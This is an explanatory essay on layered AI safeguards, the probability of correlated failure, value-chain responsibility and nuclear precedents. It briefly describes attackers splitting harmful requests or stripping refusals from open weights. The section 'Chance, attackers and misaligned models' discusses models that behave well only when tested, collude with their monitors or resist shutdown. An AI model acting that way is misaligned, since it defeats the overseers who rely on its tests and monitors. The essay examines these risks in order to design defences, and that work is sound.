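# Defence in depth for general-purpose AI: layered safeguards and who is responsible for them

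## Defence in depth and the AI value chain

Defence in depth means protecting against a harm with several safeguards, arranged so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to the harm. Each safeguard, or each group of safeguards at the same stage, is a layer. Nuclear engineers developed the idea for reactors. Infection control is a familiar parallel, since vaccines, masks and hand-washing each stop some infections but not all. Defence in depth is now also the usual description of how companies make general-purpose AI safe. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many different tasks. The best-known kind is large language models, which produce text and computer code on request. Developers of general-purpose AI filter the data a model learns from, train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen the finished product's inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it. Other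 companies and public bodies run safeguards that no developer controls, such as the checks a laboratory supplier makes before shipping an order. Protection therefore depends on how these actors divide the work and what they tell each other.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Defense in depth* defines the approach as creating "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", so that operators never rely exclusively on one layer, however robust. Independence is hard to achieve because one event or shared weakness can disable several layers at once, which is called a common-cause failure. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The fall disengaged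 one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless at once, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented detonation.

### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes each barrier between a hazard and its victim as a slice of cheese with holes. The holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they all happen to line up. They can be quantified as a layer's miss rate, the share of harmful cases that it lets through. The joint miss rate is the share that gets through every layer. It depends on the individual miss rates and heavily on correlated failure, the tendency of layers to miss the same cases more often than chance would produce.

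The Swiss cheese diagram is less clear than it looks. Perneger gave a questionnaire to visitors at a 2004 conference on health-care quality and to readers online, and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model very or quite well. On average they agreed with Perneger's reading on 15.3 of 23 points, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. The score means little, because the respondents were volunteers and the "correct" answers were one scholar's. Two of the answers are relevant to AI. When asked how to make the system safer, 89% would plug a hole and only 32% would add a slice. Fewer than one in five counted a procedure that reduces the consequences of an error as a slice. Perneger does count it, and the AI version of the diagram has a layer made largely of such procedures.

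A bigger difficulty is that Reason's model emphasises chance over deliberate action. This suits hospital errors, but a person who wants harmful help from an AI system looks for holes in its safeguards, rewords the request after each refusal, and may share whatever works. The holes therefore need not line up by chance, and a miss rate measured against last month's attacks may not hold for next month's.

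### From trenches to software

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to stop an enemy who got past the front line. Manhattan Project engineers borrowed the military language for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling, and ended in a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it. The term "defense in depth" seems to have appeared first in 1958, for plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress, using it to mean both preventing a serious accident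 and containing what escapes. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency later set out five levels, from small deviations to the aftermath of a release.

Cybersecurity practitioners adopted the term in the 2000s without agreeing on what the layers were. Some sort safeguards into physical, technical and administrative ones. Others follow the attacker's path from the edge of the network to the data. Ee and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, saw this lack of agreement as a reason to model AI safeguards on cybersecurity rather than nuclear power. They granted that layers of AI safeguards, like nuclear ones, should be independent, diverse in design and backed up. But reactors come in a few well-studied designs, their accidents tend to follow a standard course, and engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail. Operators can also bring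 a reactor to a safe state by shutting it down. AI systems change quickly and fail in many ways, and people attack them.

They proposed examining the same organisation in three ways. The functional approach is to list the kinds of safety work needed whatever the threat (governance, access control, monitoring) and check the outcomes. The lifecycle approach is to examine each phase of development and try to move safety work earlier. The threat-based approach is to start from attackers' known methods, which makes it strong against those methods but weak against new ones. As a trial, they applied the first two approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023. They found gaps in governance, in tying release decisions to the results of risk assessments, and in monitoring and incident response after release. This exercise on paper shows that the frameworks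 can find missing layers, but it cannot show whether filling the gaps would have prevented any harm.

### The account in the International AI Safety Reports

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a series of evidence reviews that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, Bengio (2025) recommended "multiple independent and overlapping layers" and compared the approach to infection control. That edition already placed some of the layers outside the model, in controls on training data (certain DNA sequences, for example) and on the equipment and reagents that an attack would need.

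The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates defence in depth with a diagram of cheese slices and names four layers. The first is training methods that limit undesired behaviour. The second is filters and other guardrails added at deployment. The third is monitoring after deployment, which includes tools that trace where AI-generated content came from. The fourth is societal resilience, which is society's ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harms that get past the other layers. The second full edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes defence in depth as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures across the stages of development and deployment.

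Control of training data should be listed separately, before these four. The diagram includes it under training, but it happens earlier, is often done by different people, and works differently. A model trained to refuse a question may still contain the answer, whereas a model that was never trained on the relevant material has less information to reveal. The 2026 edition lists data collection and curation as the first stage of development, before training.

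Bengio and colleagues write that layering safeguards "can offer much stronger protection against risks" than any one of the flawed techniques alone. They illustrate this with an analogy to infection control, not with measurements of AI systems. They also acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures, the outermost layer, work against AI-related harms.

They also write that layering addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use but does less for systemic risks, meaning those that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. In 2025, Bengio went further and judged that defence in depth was generally not sufficient for such risks, which in that edition included job losses and the concentration of the market in a few companies. Filters work by blocking individual harmful cases. If a million firms use AI to do work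 they used to pay people for, each request is permitted and harmless, so every layer rightly lets it through. Only the resilience layer has much to offer here, and the 2026 edition lists unemployment insurance and retraining among its possible measures.

### What each actor can see and change

The value chain is the sequence of actors from the supply of data and computing power to the final use of an AI system. It starts with data providers, who collect, curate, license or host the data that developers use to train models. Data providers know their own collections and can clean or withhold them, but they cannot see what a model learns from a document once a developer has mixed it with billions of others.

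Infrastructure providers supply chips, cloud computing or the platform that hosts a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and CoreWeave as examples of chip and cloud providers, and Hugging Face and GitHub as examples of hosting platforms. Infrastructure providers know their customers' accounts and can run know-your-customer checks to find out who a customer is and what the purchase is for. A hosting platform can also inspect the models on its pages and take them down. Cloud companies are in a strong position because most AI use at scale runs on their machines. According to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), only the developer can restrict particular features of a model, but the cloud company may share the power to remove it from use. Removing a model stops its harmless users along with the dangerous one.

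The developer, the organisation that trains the model, has the most information about it. It knows the training data and its own test results, and if it runs the model as a service, it can also read requests and answers. It can retrain the model, put filters around it, or close a user's account. A downstream developer modifies a model that someone else trained, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). It knows what it changed but seldom knows everything about the original model, and it can add or remove safeguards.

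A deployer uses an AI system in its own product or operations, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a hospital that has AI draft its letters. It knows the setting and can narrow what the system does there, or have staff check the output. It mostly depends on the developer's disclosures to learn about the model's weaknesses. The user, at the end of the chain, gives the system instructions or relies on its output. A user who checks an answer before acting on it adds a layer of defence against malfunction, but not against misuse, where the user is the person the other layers are meant to stop. A company can hold several of these positions at once. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, the product built on them.

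A sensible way to divide the work is to give each task to whoever can do it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns developers, downstream developers and deployers the risks for which they have the information and capability to act constructively, or substantially more of either than others in the chain. But one actor often has the information while another has the capability. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while deployers understand the context of use better. The article also warns that software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end-users who had no practical control over the risk.

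Sharing more information would help the actors in the value chain manage some risks, but not all. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm that uses AI may not know of a risk it is supposed to manage. Its suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial confidentiality. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when their separate technologies interact, and so appear only once the system is in use. Disclosure rules help with the first problem, but in the other two cases the suppliers have nothing yet to disclose. Someone has to monitor the assembled system in use and report back up the chain.

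### Open-weight models

Much of this assumes that the developer keeps the model on machines it controls. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and change them outside the developer's control. The download does not include the filters, account checks and usage logs of the developer's own service. It does include any refusals trained into the model, but whoever holds the weights can fine-tune them away. The developer also cannot recall a release, so it has no equivalent of the safe state that reactor operators can fall back on. Bengio and colleagues note that a hosting platform can delete its copy, which deters casual abusers, but copies already stored elsewhere remain. For the same reason, the developer cannot ensure that a later fix reaches everyone.

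Open models also bring benefits. Researchers can examine them, people with little money can adapt them to neglected languages, and a clinic can run one without sending patient data to anyone. But releasing a model openly changes who is responsible for the remaining layers of safeguards. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) spreads responsibility for open models across several actors, including the original providers and the adapters who fine-tune the models. The developer still chooses the training data, how to train the model, and whether to release it. After release, safety depends on adapters, hosting platforms, deployers and society at large, as well as cloud companies if whoever runs the model rents computing power. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, without any of the precautions a developer might take before a planned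 release.

### One request, followed through the layers

Suppose a person without scientific training asks an AI system for help making a dangerous pathogen. The first chance to stop this comes before the model is trained. A data provider can decline to license hazardous biological material, and a developer can filter it out of the training data, so that the model learns little that would help. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, which makes it well suited to this case. But filtering also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, and training datasets are so large that some hazardous material will slip through.

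During training, the developer can teach the model to refuse such requests, train it to resist known tricks for getting round a refusal, or try to suppress the dangerous knowledge directly. Before release, the developer can test how much the model would help a novice, and delay or restrict the release if the results are worrying. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a new model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. The companies' tests had not shown that a novice would succeed in creating biological weapons, but they could not rule out that the models might help someone do so.

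Once the model is in a product, the developer or deployer can limit access to its advanced biological abilities to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. It can also run a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classes as harmful. A deployer whose product only helps people with their tax returns can block biology altogether. Our novice might respond by splitting the project into small, innocent-looking questions. A classifier that checks one message at a time may pass them all, but staff or software reviewing the account over several weeks could detect the pattern, and the company could then close the account. The tools that trace AI-generated content, which the diagram places in its third layer, help less here than with faked videos, though investigators might be able to use them to identify which system had produced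 a set of instructions.

If the person has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its refusals, the product's filters and the account review no longer apply. A hosting platform can still take down versions modified for harmful purposes, and a cloud company can cut off a customer once it learns what they are using its machines for, but neither can stop someone who runs the model at home.

The novice who has instructions still needs materials, and the companies that sell them may have nothing to do with AI. A firm that makes DNA to order can screen the sequence against known dangers and ask who the customer is, and sellers of reagents and equipment can also ask who is buying. These checks work whether the person got the instructions from a library or from any AI model. Bengio and colleagues class them as part of societal resilience, among the measures that resist a shock before it occurs.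 The remaining measures apply if the attempt succeeds. Public health agencies detect the outbreak early, trace contacts and impose quarantines, and governments draw on stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics.

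## The probability theory of layered safeguards

Suppose two layers guard against the novice's request for help with a pathogen: the refusals trained into the model, and a classifier that screens whatever the model answers. Each has a miss rate of 10%. The share of harmful requests that gets past both is the share that the refusals miss, multiplied by the classifier's miss rate on *those particular requests*. This second rate is the problem, because tests of the classifier on its own do not measure it.

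Two layers are independent if one missing a case doesn't change the probability that the other misses it. The second layer's miss rate on cases the first layer missed is then the same as its ordinary miss rate, so the joint miss rate is p₁ × p₂. If each layer misses 10% of cases, both miss 1%. Repeating this step for each further layer gives the product rule, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much depends on independence by comparing one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they do so in 10% of cases, which is worse than the single safeguard's 1%.

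The rule also needs a separate calculation for each kind of threat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant at an insurance company, with miss rates chosen for illustration. When a user types a malicious instruction, the model refuses 60% of the time, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 6% get through. When the instruction is hidden in a document that the assistant looks up, 80% get past the model alone and 76% still get through with the input filter added, because that filter does not scan the document. Attempts to retrieve files the user has no right to see pass all three layers every time, and only access controls on the files stop them. Applying the 6% figure to all three threats would therefore badly underestimate the other two. The two filters together also block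 nearly 5% of legitimate requests.

### When layers miss the same cases

To allow for correlation, give each layer a variable that equals 1 when it misses a case and 0 when it catches it. The joint miss rate is the average of the product of the two variables. That average equals the product of their separate averages, p₁p₂, plus their covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). So the joint miss rate is

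P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this formula to analyse stacks of safeguards around language models. The formula is exact for two layers that judge the same input. If each layer has a miss rate of 10%, the square root is 0.09. The joint miss rate is then 1% at ρ = 0, matching the product rule, and 10% at ρ = 1, the same as with one layer. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of AI models judging the same proposed actions. At that correlation, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487, or about 4.9%, nearly five times the rate for independent layers.

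The second layer still catches about half of what the first lets through, though an independent layer would have caught nine-tenths. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first admits. To be worth adding, it must help enough to justify its cost and the legitimate requests it blocks.

As Yang notes, the correlation between two layers' misses cannot reach 1 unless their miss rates are equal, so a low correlation can be misleading. Suppose one layer misses 1% of cases, another misses 10%, and the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. The weaker layer then adds nothing, yet the correlation is only 0.30. Two layers that each miss 10% could have the same correlation and together miss only 3.7%. Comparing pairs of safeguards therefore requires the miss rates as well as the correlation. With three or more layers, the miss rates and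 pairwise correlations still do not determine how often all the layers miss the same case.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

Reliability engineers often approach the same problem by looking at the causes of failure. They call parallel components that do the same job "channels". In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, which disable every channel at once, and the rest affect only that channel.

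Suppose two backup pumps each fail 1% of the times they are needed, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, such as a flood, that disables both. The shared cause then disables both pumps 0.1% of the time. Each pump also fails on its own 0.9% of the time, so both fail by coincidence 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of the time. In total, both pumps fail about 0.108% of the time, which is about eleven times as often as if their failures were independent (1% × 1% = 0.01%).

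The flood accounts for nearly all of the 0.108%. Adding a third pump of the same kind leaves the figure at about 0.1%, although the product rule gives one failure in a million. Making each pump ten times as reliable, with β unchanged, reduces joint failure only about tenfold, where the product rule gives a hundredfold reduction. Moving one pump uphill would do more than either change. A small correlation raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. The correlation between the pumps is only about 0.1, yet it makes joint failure more than ten times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. The same correlation between layers that each miss 10% of cases would less than double their joint miss rate.

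The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables either every safeguard or none. The value of β has to come from records of past failures or from judgement, and the records for AI safeguards are short. Possible common causes are easier to name. Darapaneni and colleagues point to a checking model from the same family as the model it checks, since the same input may fool both, and to input and output filters that both fail to parse an Indian language written in Latin letters. In the second case, miss rates measured in English would not reveal the problem.

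### Why separately built components fail together

A second copy of a component is a good defence against wear, because if one valve sticks, another probably will not stick at the same moment. But as *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains, a program with a design fault will mishandle the same input every time until someone fixes the fault, and so will an exact copy. For this reason, according to *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky), nuclear plants commonly use protection channels of different designs, each able to shut the reactor down. The software equivalent is N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. Its early advocates assumed that separately written versions would fail independently.

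The classic test of that assumption is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

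Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed at once on two cases. The shared mistakes were not confined to programmers taught at one university. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but this is false in borderline cases because numerical precision is limited. Others checked only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more versions, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

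The experiment covered one small problem, and none of the programs was much longer than a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming might still work, only less well than the theory predicted. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) supports both points. It repeated the experiment by giving the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the screening, two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Using different languages did surprisingly little to prevent shared failures. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs had faults, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was again geometrical, with the agents drawing the wrong circle around three points.

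Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in threes, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. They take this as strong evidence for the method, but a good part of the gain comes from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. Voting also could not help where two of the three programs shared the circle fault. Nearly a third of the trios still failed, on an average of about 416 cases each.

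Eckhardt and Lee had already explained that failures can coincide even when the teams never communicate, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and two layers each miss 5% of ordinary cases and 55% of hard ones, independently within each group. Each layer misses 10% of cases overall, so the product rule predicts that both will miss 1%. But they both miss 0.25% of ordinary cases and about 30% of hard ones, which is 3.25% of all cases, more than three times the prediction. The excess comes entirely from the variation in difficulty.

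Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods, for which different cases may be hard. If each layer in the example has its own hard tenth, and the two tenths do not overlap, the joint miss rate drops to 0.75%, which is lower than it would be if the layers failed independently. This is the theoretical argument for combining safeguards of different kinds, such as a language model that reads a DNA order's paperwork and a program that compares its sequence with a list. The theory does not guarantee that any given pair will do better than independent layers would.

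Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. If both learned from the same data, the checker may miss the flaws that the writer tends to produce. Buying from different vendors may not solve this, because vendors train on overlapping public data. Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair by comparing how often the checker misses flaws from the writer it is paired with and how often it misses flaws from other sources. These measurements would need repeating as pairs change. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging each version makes the versions more reliable but possibly also more alike in their remaining faults.

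### Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques

Overlap can only be measured by counting failures. There are few or no failures to count for methods meant to keep future, much more capable AI systems safe, so Dung and Mai tried to reason about the overlap in advance. In October 2025 they compared seven alignment techniques (methods of getting AI systems to behave as intended) against seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

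Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies now train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training favours what they rate highly. With AI feedback, another model rates the outputs according to written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one will learn the intended behaviour without the supervisor's errors. The other four are debate, representation engineering, iterated amplification and Scientist AI. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering involves finding and altering the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems and uses the combined result to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed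 system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

Their summary table gives these verdicts:

| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the extra cost or weaker performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
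| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
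| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The last weakness in the table is the most widely shared. The three techniques that fit current practice share almost all their weaknesses, as one would expect, since they adjust the same kind of model in much the same way. Stacking them would add little protection against the conditions in the table. Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ more from the other techniques but cost the most. Debate and representation engineering fall in between, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them because only dangerous generalisation would make both fail.

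The table's entries are judgements, and some conflict with the paper's own text. In the table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. In the text they count growing capabilities against Scientist AI, but in the table they leave the question open. They call the analysis exploratory and their list of conditions incomplete. The table also can't be used to calculate ρ, because a yes or no doesn't give the probability that a condition will arise, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition need not fail on the same occasions.

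The comparison is also biased towards untried techniques. Dung and Mai know of no leading AI system trained by iterated amplification, and Scientist AI is still a proposal, so researchers have had less opportunity to discover how either fails. The comparison deliberately leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so most of it concerns a single layer, the training of the model. Overlap between the failure modes of training techniques does not imply overlap with those of an account review or a check by a DNA supplier. The comparison is most useful as a list of places to look for correlated failure once there is something to measure.

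### Chance, attackers and misaligned models

The formulas so far apply to cases that arrive at random, in proportions that testers can sample. Ordinary malfunctions are roughly like this. For example, if a hospital's AI system makes mistakes when drafting letters and a doctor checks the drafts, a good sample of letters will show both miss rates and the overlap.

A human attacker chooses which requests to try. Even one who picks them at random benefits from repetition. If the layers' joint miss rate is 1%, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. At 4.9%, twenty attempts give the same chance. A skilled attacker should need fewer. Security then depends on whether the attacker can find any request that every layer misses, rather than on how often the layers' misses overlap on average.

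This objection is serious for the product rule but less so for layering. Defenders can observe attempts. With a joint miss rate of 1%, monitoring that closes the account after ten tries cuts the clumsy attacker's chance of success from 63% to just under 10%, at least until they open another account. Layers can also make a successful request harder to find. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that one filter may catch a request worded to fool another, so very few requests may get past every layer. But layers that run in sequence can also change what later ones receive, so the two argue that the whole may be stronger or weaker than separate tests of each layer suggest. Measuring its strength requires attacking the assembled system. Ghanem adds that attacks developed against one model often work on similar ones, which is a reason to use different kinds of layers.

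A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, poses a harder problem. Unlike a human attacker, who starts outside the safeguards, the model is inside several of them and may have written or be operating others. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, the miss rates measured in testing reveal little about later use, and running more tests does not help. It might also collude with the model assigned to monitor it, especially if the two are similar. Several apparently separate layers could then depend on the same assumption, that the model is not working against them.

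The natural response is to keep some layers beyond the model's reach. Ghanem argues that when attackers have corrupted the data or models behind every automatic check, the only safeguard left is the authority to halt the system from outside, and the same reasoning applies to a misaligned model. A simple program with fixed limits could trigger the halt, provided that a person is responsible for setting those limits. Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative training methods in reserve in case models begin to resist shutdown. Neither proposal comes with a failure rate, so for this threat the probability theory is more useful for exposing shared assumptions than for calculating risk.

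### Does a backup make people careless?

All of this treats miss rates as fixed, but critics have long argued that adding a layer changes the others. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that safety devices add parts and interactions, which can cause accidents in complex, tightly linked systems. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned that people who know there is a backup may leave the work to it, and that organisations may take more risks because they feel protected. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that when several defences protect a system, breaching one has no visible effect. Pressure to save time and money can then wear down each defence in turn, and no accident happens until the last one fails.

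Engineering researchers accept the point about complexity. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can reduce overall reliability simply by adding components, and Littlewood and colleagues write that complex redundant structures bring new forms of unreliability. Keeping teams independent also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 because doing so would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

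The evidence on complacency concerns people who supervise automation. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that experts as well as novices stop checking a system that is usually right, and that training does not fix this. Suppose a reviewer working alone would miss 10% of harmful cases, but misses 30% of those that have already passed a filter that itself misses 10%. If the layers' failures are not otherwise correlated, the pair lets through 3%. That is three times the 1% given by the product rule, but still much better than either layer alone. If both layers slackened equally, each would have to miss more than about 32% before the pair did worse than one careful layer that misses 10%. This can happen if the developer and the deployer each rely on the other to check.

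The objection is a strong reason not to trust a calculated joint miss rate, but a weaker reason not to have a second layer at all. To address it, operators can test each layer by itself and investigate every catch by a later layer as a failure of the earlier one. Ghanem recommends inserting known faults into reviewers' work to keep them alert, and having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Judging first deals with correlation directly, since a person who reads the machine's verdict first tends to repeat its mistakes.

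### One strong guarantee or many weak layers

If layers overlap and make people careless, the effort might be better spent on one effective safeguard. Dung and Mai call this the unitary model of AI safety. Its most ambitious version is safety by design, which aims to build systems with principled guarantees instead of patching dangerous ones afterwards.

The arithmetic gives some support to relying on one strong safeguard. The two pumps, each failing 1% of the time with a tenth of failures shared, do about as well as one pump that fails 0.1% of the time, and a single pump leaves less to maintain. The advantage could be greater against an attacker, because a mathematical proof that a system never does a certain thing covers every input, including the ones an attacker would search for.

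Without a proof, however, it is hard to know that a safeguard is that good. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers need to see about 4,600 cases without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand. For once in ten thousand, they need about 46,000. Layering can reduce the testing if the layers fail independently. Two layers that each fail once in a hundred then need only about 460 clean tests each, and the product rule gives a joint failure rate of one in ten thousand. Confirming that joint rate directly, without assuming independence, takes 46,000 clean tests of the whole system, as many as a single safeguard would need.

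Proof avoids the sampling problem but has other limits. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, an operating system core that its developers proved matches its specification. The proof depends on assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and the start-up code, and it cannot show that the specification itself was right. Even a proof of this kind is difficult for neural networks, and a requirement such as "never help anyone cause serious harm" is hard to state exactly. Dung and Mai add that a provably safe system might perform too poorly for anyone to use. They conclude that defence in depth is the better model, since no single technique guarantees enough safety where a failure would be catastrophic.

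On present evidence that seems right, but the two approaches are less opposed than the debate suggests. A partial guarantee works well as a layer because it is likely to fail for different reasons from a trained refusal or a filter. The two approaches compete mainly for funding and over how developers build their systems. Scientist AI, for example, would need new designs and training methods, and it may not combine with current ones. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for such a system while their rivals do not, and suggest that publicly funded projects would be better placed to build one.

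## Nuclear power's accident record

Nuclear engineers have relied on defence in depth since the 1950s, and investigators have described its worst failures in detail. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published the standard statement of the approach in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually called INSAG-10. The report distinguishes barriers from levels.

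Barriers physically separate radioactive material from the public. A running water-cooled reactor typically has four: the solid fuel, the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed circuit that carries the cooling water, and the containment, usually a strong building around the reactor. Levels are sets of equipment and procedures. The first four levels protect the barriers and limit what escapes, and the fifth protects people after a large release.

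| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, careful choice of site, high-quality construction, trained operators |
| 2 | Detect failures and return the plant to normal | Automatic controls and limits, alarms, regular inspection |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency cooling and other safety systems, accident procedures |
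| 4 | Control more severe accidents and limit their consequences | Additional equipment, improvised use of existing equipment, protection of the containment |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, restrictions on food |

The accidents in the third row, such as a break in a main cooling pipe, make up the plant's design basis, the events its designers must show it can withstand. INSAG gave priority to prevention because a plant close to its normal state behaves more predictably than a damaged one. But it did not let a strong level make up for a weak one. Good accident management does not excuse a poor design, and even a very well-designed plant still needs evacuation plans.

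### Independence and missing elements

INSAG-10 requires that failures at one level, or even at several, not disable the levels that follow. Fires, floods and earthquakes threaten this independence because they can cause an accident and also disable the equipment needed to deal with it. Engineers therefore separate duplicate systems with walls or distance, and use different kinds of equipment to guard against shared mistakes in design or maintenance. Sometimes no independent level is possible. For example, nothing would reliably make up for the sudden rupture of a reactor vessel, so engineers use better materials, wider safety margins and repeated inspections to make a rupture less likely.

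Independence also makes safety easier to measure, because each component then needs only moderate reliability and fails often enough for engineers to estimate its failure rate.

Operators also may not keep a plant running with one element of its defences missing on the grounds that the others remain. At full power, all of them should normally be available. Otherwise, each postponed repair could look harmless by itself, and the defences could weaken unnoticed, as Rasmussen warned. INSAG also told operators to look for the root causes of minor incidents, even when a later level of defence had prevented any harm, and especially when the incident could have affected more than one level.

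### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at a reactor in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, then stuck open. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the control-room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. The operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. They had no instrument that measured the water level around the core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, which was high. To stop the tank from filling completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted.

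Level 1 failed when the pumps stopped and the valve stuck. At level 2, misleading instrument readings concealed the leak. Level 3 was supplying emergency water until the operators, misled by the same readings, reduced it. The readings therefore undermined two levels. INSAG calls a mistake like the operators' an error of commission, meaning a wrong action rather than a missed step. It regards such errors as an important source of common-cause failure because an operator can interfere with several safeguards at once.

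The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

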